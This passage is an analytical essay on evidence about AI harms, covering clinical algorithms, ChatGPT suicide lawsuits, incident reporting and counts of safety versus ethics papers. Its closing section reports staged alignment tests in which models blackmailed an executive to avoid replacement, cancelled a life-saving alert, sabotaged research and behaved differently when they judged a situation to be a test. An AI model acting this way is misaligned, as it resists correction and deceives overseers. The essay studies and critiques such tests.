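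Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one has trouble getting appointments and costs $6,000 a year while the other costs $10,000. An algorithm that uses predicted cost to measure need will rank the first patient as less in need, even if its forecasts are perfect. American health care spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software made this error across a whole population. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

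No individual referral would have exposed the problem. Patients the software did not select might never have learned that the programme existed, and the software was working as designed.

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, had sold hundreds of hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It also raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and roughly seven out of eight of those alerts were false. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

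Epic had reported better results, and one of the study's researchers accepted that the company's analysis wasn't wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

### The sepsis model since 2021

Both audits are now dated. Epic released a second version of its model in 2022, which uses a different statistical method and can be tuned by hospitals to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The study measured the chance that a model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, which would be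 0.5 for random guessing. That chance ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one.

Most alerts are still false. If each hospital sets the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients who trigger it have sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% under the old version. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varies by hospital, and was 14 at the University of Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

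Even these results may overstate the model's accuracy. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got 0.86 when they judged each patient by the highest score before sepsis began, which is the usual method, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. Doctors see scores as they arrive and can't know which will be the highest, so the lower figure is probably closer to their experience. Wong and colleagues also tested single scores, and their results, from 0.72 to 0.86, dropped less.

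They also looked for the kind of unfairness that Obermeyer and colleagues had found. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they saw no sign that it depended separately on age, sex, race or ethnicity. This is only partly reassuring, because their definition of sepsis required that doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised did not count as cases, so the audit could not show whether doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group.

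As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts save lives.

### What doctors miss when the AI is off

An algorithm can also do harm by changing how doctors work when they aren't using it. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen raise the share of examinations that find an adenoma by about eight percentage points, according to a review of 20 randomised trials.

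*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics in roughly the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced it. They introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
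|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients instead of 145. No patient could have reported this aggregate harm, because a missed adenoma usually causes no symptoms at the time and even experienced doctors have always missed some.

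*Deskilling* may be the wrong word for it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have lost much skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that people who get used to prompts become less focused without them.

The drop may also have had other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, although adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. Detection fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, which can happen by chance alone. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind,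 found per examination did not change.

If the effect is real, it affects how the trials should be interpreted. In a trial that began after AI arrived, detection would be 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, which would look like a gain of almost 3 points. Yet detection with AI was about 3 points lower than in the clinics' earlier results, though that difference could easily be chance. Randomising patients can't correct for this, because the same doctors treat both groups and AI would already have changed how they work. Doctors who never use AI would be a fairer comparison group.

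### From a lawsuit to 1.2 million people

In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company's systems had detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT were but had not ended them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports the company's defence that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

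Fortune counted seven new suits in November, four of them over suicides. By June 2026 a San Francisco court was handling 12 such cases together, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

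On the day the Raines filed the first suit, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, as Bloomberg Law noted in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A week later, the company announced a 120-day plan, which Axios described in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The plan included sending some conversations with people in acute distress to a more careful model.

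On 27 October, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

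OpenAI didn't attribute the disclosure to the lawsuits, and some of the work had probably begun before them. But the order of events suggests that a few terrible cases at least hastened the publication of a figure that outsiders couldn't calculate, rather than crowding out attention to systemic harms.

The 1.2 million is a count of people who seemed to be in danger, and doesn't measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Many would have been suicidal even if they had never used a chatbot. Some may have felt worse after the conversation, and others may have called a crisis line because of it. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many of these people hurt themselves and how many would have done so without ChatGPT.

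The count is also rough because false alarms can outnumber real cases when real cases are this rare, as with the hypothetical moderation classifier. Multiplying the weekly count by 52 would not give a reliable yearly total, since many of the same people may be counted week after week. OpenAI gave no breakdown by age, although several of the lawsuits concern teenagers.

OpenAI estimated that its changes had cut the rate at which ChatGPT's responses fell short of the company's standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not publish the rate itself, which is the most important missing figure. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one response in such a conversation a week, ChatGPT would still give 42,000 poor responses a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

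OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists compare more than 1,800 responses from different models. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they judged that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The company had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so these results don't show how often models give undesirable answers in ordinary conversations. Across all subjects, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precise any such audit can be. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

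The disclosure covered suicide, psychosis and mania, and emotional dependence on the chatbot. It included no figures for wrong doses or missed diagnoses, which may be far more common but had not led to a similar series of wrongful-death suits. A dramatic case can lead a company to measure one kind of harm but not others.

### What incident reports leave out

Regulators' records also depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. In the United States, medical device makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

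*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that could be linked to AI devices. Fewer than five products accounted for more than 98% of them, mainly a machine that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood sugar. These products aren't necessarily the most dangerous, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. Two reports recorded a death, but neither description attributed it to the device. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional.

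Better paperwork would fix some of this, but not the main problem. If a device gives a patient an 80% probability of having a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, but Babic and colleagues point out that no report about a single patient would show this.

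Differences in error rates between groups are even harder to detect. A database might hold 60 reports of a device missing a disease in white patients and 40 in Black patients. If the device examined 6,000 white patients and 2,000 Black patients who had the disease, it missed 1% of the white patients' cases and 2% of the Black patients' cases. If it examined 3,000 white patients and 4,000 Black patients with the disease, the rates are reversed. The reports would be identical in both cases, and MAUDE doesn't record how many patients a device has examined.

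Publicity can distort the record further. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* warns that MAUDE has both under-reporting and "stimulated reporting", in which attention to a problem leads more people to report it. A well-known failure may therefore seem to become more common just because people have heard of it.

Reports miss many of the problems that lead to recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices and searched for them in MAUDE and in the safety notices of 18 European countries. They found nothing in either for 826 devices, but manufacturers recalled 22 of these. Since there were 43 recalled devices in total, about half had no matching report or notice, though some reports may exist under names that the search didn't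 match. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, although other differences between the devices may explain part of the gap.

Incident reports still reveal failures that an audit might not test for. Babic and colleagues describe a hospital monitoring system with only two reports against it, both because it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. An audit of the system's heart-rate accuracy would have missed this, and it doesn't take a large sample to see that such a failure could kill someone.

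Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers help find the other kind of error by sending regular updates on who is using their devices and how the devices perform, including results for different groups of patients. The FDA has moved partly in this direction. Its 2025 draft guidance, which *From Bench to Bedside* discusses, advises manufacturers to plan how they will monitor a device's performance after it goes on sale. But monitoring will reveal unequal errors only if it compares groups, and the makers of most AI devices on the American market don't even disclose which kinds of patients they tested them on.

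## What AI safety papers study, counted

Crawford and Calo complained in 2016 about how researchers spend their time. One way to check is to count what they publish, as Martinho and colleagues did when they looked for mentions of the trolley problem in papers on self-driving cars. It is fairly easy to tell whether a paper mentions the trolley problem, but harder to decide whether it counts as AI safety. A paper showing that a chatbot insults speakers of a certain dialect could be safety research, ethics research or both.

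To count what AI safety papers study, researchers choose a set of conferences, journals or institutions and write a definition of safety, which often determines the result. They then apply the definition to each paper by hand, with a keyword list or with a language model, usually using only the title and abstract.

### What counts as safety

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defined AI safety very broadly. In November 2023 they searched two databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential works. They kept 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that makes a model less accurate. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that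 AI safety continues the kind of engineering that keeps aircraft and power stations safe. But searching for "robust" was bound to find many papers on robustness to bad data, and they left out the online forums where people worried about extinction publish much of their work.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences for keywords and estimated that about 12% of papers in 2025 were about safety. They counted discrimination and hate speech as safety topics, and found that these, along with false information, were the most common. By their count, harms to people's minds were neglected. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with cognitive or mental health, and none dealt with deskilling, which Budzyń and colleagues looked for in Polish clinics.

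Two other studies classified many of the same papers and got very different results. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counted work on robustness and explainability as safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a narrower definition, taken from AI companies' safety frameworks, in which safety research tries to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Of 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had labelled as safety, *Whose Safety?* classified 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. The two studies agreed much more on ethics papers, where their labels matched 81% of the time.

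Silva and Oduro normally class a paper on social bias in a language model as ethics, whereas Chalkidis and Søgaard class it as safety. Neither definition of safety is wrong, but the claim that "safety research ignores discrimination" can be true under one and false under the other.

### 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing, and three ethics and society. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning, and kept doubtful cases for further review. A variant of the same model reread the 8,374 candidates for safety and ethics and dropped those in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

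To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a second model, Gemma 4, repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as a candidate, and 85% of the time on whether its abstract mentioned harm to people. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.89 for the first question and 0.70 for the second. It was only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was a main concern, so the exact totals are uncertain. One author then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's label in 96 (73%). This check can't catch mistakes that both models made.

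| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety overtook ethics in 2025, after growing fastest between 2023 and 2024. Ethics stayed between about 5% and 7% of papers throughout.

Three subjects that are not directly about catastrophe make up 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 35%. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, accounts for 19%, and alignment training for 18%. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about the subjects that feature in warnings of disaster. Fourteen of these are about scheming and deception by AI models, eleven are about tests for dangerous capabilities, two are about *control* (preventing a model from doing damage even if it tries to), and one is about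 biological risk.

That 1.3% probably understates the interest in catastrophe. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main subject, so if researchers study a model's inner workings because they fear it will deceive people, their paper counts only as interpretability. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Safety researchers often publish in preprints and blog posts, and databases can miss company research. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large research database, and had to collect them from the company's website.

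Papers about doomsday have not filled the main conferences, if that is what critics mean. A more plausible version of their claim is that fear of catastrophe attracts funding for research on other subjects, such as interpretability, and draws people away from ethics. Testing this version requires estimating how much ethics research would have been done without that fear.

### Did safety displace ethics?

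The simplest assumption is that ethics would have kept its 2020 share of papers, in which case the ten conferences would have accepted about 920 ethics papers in 2025. They accepted 1,213, so on this assumption ethics lost no papers. Safety and ethics together rose from 5% to 12% of accepted papers, while the rest of machine learning fell from 95% to 88%.

The assumption is crude because ChatGPT gave researchers new reasons to study both subjects. Ethics might have grown even faster if safety had not attracted some of the same students and supervisors. In the crowding-out notation, *s* is 1,213, but *s*₀ could be well above 920.

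The critics' case is stronger for the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, where most AI researchers publish. By 2025, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers there, while safety had reached 6.4%. But the number of ethics papers at these seven conferences grew. They accepted 836 in 2025, more than the 318 that all ten conferences accepted in 2020.

Conferences can also expand more easily than the half-hour news broadcasts that Eisensee and Strömberg studied. In five years, these ten conferences nearly tripled the number of papers they accepted, so they could accept more safety papers without accepting fewer ethics papers. Prizes, academic posts and senior researchers' attention may be scarcer, and safety work could have received more of these without reducing the number of ethics papers.

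Few ethics papers focus on structural harm either. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 42% are mainly about fairness and discrimination and 23% about privacy and surveillance. Only 33 papers are mainly about environmental and societal impact, and 58 about labour, including data labelling. Even if every safety researcher had worked on ethics instead, few might have chosen these subjects.

### Who works with whom

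Following individual researchers would be a better test of displacement. If safety had drawn people away from ethics, some authors who wrote about fairness in 2020 should have been writing about safety by 2025. Nobody seems to have published that analysis, but Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authors comes close.

They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. Then they drew a network of the authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same field. Their other figures imply that the share would be about 51% if authors chose collaborators without regard to field.

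Such separate networks make a large migration from ethics to safety less likely, but they don't rule it out. More than half of the authors in the network (2,328 of 4,564) had written papers containing keywords from both fields. Some may have moved from one field to the other, and others may have worked in both all along. Roytburg and Miller combined all the years from 2020 to 2025, so their network doesn't show who moved.

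They also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety to ethics. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors rather than from a split between the fields.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) measured whether AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's ideas. It covered 3,555 papers from two ethics conferences and a collection of safety research that included preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and whether it combined ideas from both. In total, 95.4% of the papers showed little or no engagement or integration.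 Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright, 26 of them from ethics, so the distraction argument common in opinion columns is rare in the research literature. These scores are somewhat subjective. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers, their ratings agreed only modestly with the model's, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the later figures are less independent.

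AI ethics and AI safety researchers study many of the same problems, though they seldom discuss each other. Both study models whose decisions nobody can explain, benchmarks that don't measure what they are supposed to, and weak regulation. Some subjects come up almost only in one field. For example, ethics researchers study whether people can challenge an automated decision, while safety researchers study AI systems that improve themselves.

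The gap between the fields matters most when a safeguard from one causes harm that the other studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic speech made language models more biased against marginalised groups. Among the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined ideas from both, they found only six on how AI systems that are safe individually can fail together.

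### Studying models and studying people

Silva and Oduro also recorded what kind of evidence each paper used. Here the fields differ more than they do in size.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
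| An audit of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers almost always study models rather than the people who use them. Ethics researchers study people and deployed systems more, but still not very often. An audit like Obermeyer and colleagues' study of hospital software would be unusual among either field's conference papers.

Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The contrast results partly from their rules. They did not count a mention of "harmful content" or catastrophic risk by itself as a mention of harm to people. An abstract about preventing a model from helping to cause a catastrophe could therefore count as mentioning no harm to people, even though the catastrophe might kill thousands. They also defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so the ethics figure was likely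 to be high.

The study focused mainly on race. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentioned it, and none named Black communities. The study acknowledges that this is partly because it classed most work on social bias as ethics, so it also examined how the abstracts of all 254 race-focused papers, across both safety and ethics, described the harm. Only three used the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures (toxicity filters or alignment training) harmed speakers of African American English, but still described this harm as an ethical problem.

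Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to interpret these results. Wynter argues that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. In Silva and Oduro's view, AI safety reserves the word "catastrophe" for harms that would affect him, and calls harm to Black people "bias". The counts are consistent with this interpretation, but there are also more ordinary explanations. Testing a model on a benchmark is quicker and cheaper than recruiting participants or getting access to a system in use. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers prefer harms that are easy to identify in a model's output and likely to yield a publication, though they say this is largely their impression.

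Research on race also did not shrink as safety research grew. The number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, faster than the conferences grew as a whole. However, more than half of all race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, where few safety researchers publish.

### What companies publish

Companies have the best data on how people use AI systems, but they publish little research on that use. Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies' safety work was increasingly about alignment and testing before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

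Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The true figures are probably higher, because the keyword list was short. For medicine it contained only "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper about chatbots that give patients bad advice.

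They blame the companies' commercial interests and an ideology centred on existential risk, but they don't test either explanation. Universities have less commercial reason to avoid these subjects, yet the subjects made up only a slightly larger share of their papers. One likely reason is that outside researchers can't see most of the data. Counting papers also understates the companies' influence, since their papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers.

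The documents that companies release with new models are similarly uneven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that nearly all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while testing for responsible AI is increasing but not keeping up with the technology. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 release reports from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers averaged 0.77 when evaluating their own models, and outside evaluators averaged 2.64. The comparison favors the outside evaluators because the researchers found their work by searching for evaluations of these subjects.

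Changes in the developers' scores over time are more informative. The average for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Some of these quarters included only a few models, so the bias figures in particular may not show a lasting trend.

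Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers, which gives more direct evidence about motives than counting papers does. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies don't report environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Others mentioned shortages of staff and good tests. Ten interviews are too few to establish why developers neglect systemic harm, but people could neglect it for all of these reasons without thinking about catastrophe.

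Spending might show priorities better than paper counts do, since one paper can cost far more than another. None of these studies measured spending, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding among their open questions. Marcus estimates that people worried about AI doom have raised close to a billion dollars, but there is no matching total for AI ethics. The Ford Foundation's grants to critics of the industry are only individual examples, so we can't calculate either field's share of research funding from these figures.

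## Staged tests and incidents in alignment research

Silva and Oduro found very few safety papers mainly about scheming or deception by AI models. Yet the press widely reported one experiment on the subject, in which AI models blackmailed a company executive. The experiment looks like alignment research's version of the trolley problem, since researchers invented the story, limited the options and got a shocking result.

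### The blackmail scenario

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also described a safety test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to company emails showing that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers left it two real options, accepting the replacement or using the affair to prevent it. In most runs, it threatened to expose the engineer. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) and Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) covered the result the next day.

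A month later Anthropic published results for 16 models from several companies. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models had much lower rates in modified versions of the test, according to iAfrica, with 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for its o4-mini.

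The researchers also varied the scenario. VentureBeat reported that models still used blackmail when the replacement would pursue the same goals, so blackmail did not require a conflict over goals. Explicit instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In the most extreme version, the executive was in mortal danger in a server room, and most models cancelled the emergency alert that could have saved him.

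Anthropic's researchers thought that such similar behaviour in different companies' models suggested a basic risk in AI *agents*, models that carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision. But they had not seen this behaviour in real use. Their tests forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real workplace would usually offer other options, and they called the server-room version "extremely contrived".

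When the researchers asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it judged to be real and 6.5% of those it judged to be a test. This difference makes the headline rates especially hard to interpret, because staged tests may understate how often a model would misbehave if nothing suggested a test. But the judgements were not randomly assigned, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

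The model in this scenario could avoid harming anyone by letting the company replace it, so it does not face a trolley-style dilemma. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained by its developer to be harmless would still do something plainly wrong under pressure. One online critic compared the test to putting a model in a trolley problem, watching it pull the switch and accusing it of murder. A researcher who had worked on the study replied that the models had also used blackmail when only their own replacement was at stake, which is a much weaker justification than saving five people.

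### Chimpanzees, desserts and controls

In July 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticised this kind of work in detail. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on *scheming*, the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence of real language. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee signed and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting it.

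Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also object to loose definitions. A study of models that cheat at chess counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, although an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

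Summerfield and colleagues' argument about control conditions applies most directly to vivid cases. In many experiments, a model gets two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes follows the wrong one. They suggest testing the same conflict with an innocuous story, in which the model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model were just as inconsistent there, the original result would be alarming because of its story rather than the model's behaviour.

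Summerfield and colleagues criticise the blackmail study because its designers closed off other ways to reach the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in less contrived circumstances. They don't rule out scheming, and say they want better evidence because the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

The researcher from the blackmail study agreed that controls are essential for estimating how likely a behaviour is. But the study was red-teaming, which aims to find weaknesses. Anthropic had trained its models never to do things like blackmail, so a single counterexample proves that the training had a gap. The researcher also described the work as an early step towards finding the most realistic situations in which models still misbehave.

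They disagreed more sharply about language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster is not evidence of criminal intentions. The researcher replied that users mostly deal with the character a model plays, so that character's conduct matters for safety whatever lies behind it. This seems right for a model with access to a company's email, since a threatening message does the same damage with or without intent.

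The red-teaming defence is sound, but it doesn't cover all of the study's purposes. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That aim is legitimate, but a policymaker who remembers only the 96% figure may mistake it for a forecast.

Another critic rewrote the scenario to make it more realistic. The company was now making an ordinary switch to another developer's model, and its staff behaved more professionally. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but it still tried to obstruct the change in about half, for example by leaking the affair to colleagues or inventing technical objections. The critic found this more alarming than the original results. The critic then changed one instruction that few readers of the headline will see,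 and the results were drastically different. The instruction had told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

The post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes measuring how long it takes people to make a model misbehave. Blackmail is probably rarer in practice if an expert needs a week to elicit it from a model than if a beginner can do so in five minutes.

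Later papers on staged tests have reported the tests' limits more fully. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each through a story about an AI laboratory whose research agent had objected to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one, while the other ten models never did. A model that never sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues warn that the results can't rank models, because they had searched for failures and adjusted the story to particular models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

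### Training on the test

Anthropic then studied why its models had failed the blackmail test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the main cause was safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and did not cover agents with tools. They suspect that the model read the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued it in the style of science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

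Kutasov and colleagues compared two remedies. The obvious one was to train the model on thousands of invented scenarios that closely resembled the test. The other was to train it on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved afterwards, averaged over staged tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

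| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with better ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about scenarios like the test, although the conversations contained no threats to the model and gave it no tools. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits. Anthropic had already used such scenarios to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never used blackmail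 in the test but misbehaved far more often than Anthropic's later models in unfamiliar situations.

This is a serious problem for an agenda built on scenarios, because a scenario that serves as a warning often becomes a measure of progress. Suppose the fault behind the blackmail also causes trouble in a hundred other situations. A developer that trains its model on copies of the blackmail test can cut the model's score from 22% to 1% without changing how it behaves in the other hundred, and the test will no longer detect the fault. A rule that required a low score on one famous test would encourage developers to do this.

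The finding also bears on Basl and Behrends's imagined disagreement between two programmers about whether to train a car on unavoidable crashes. Language models, at least, generalized poorly from practice on dramatic cases and well from explanations of the principles behind good decisions. The advice conversations dealt with undramatic problems, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.

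The dramatic test was still useful because it helped expose the gap. Anthropic has used the broader methods on every model since Claude Opus 4.5, along with documents about how Claude should behave and stories about AIs that act well. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other developers might get different results. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

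### July 2026

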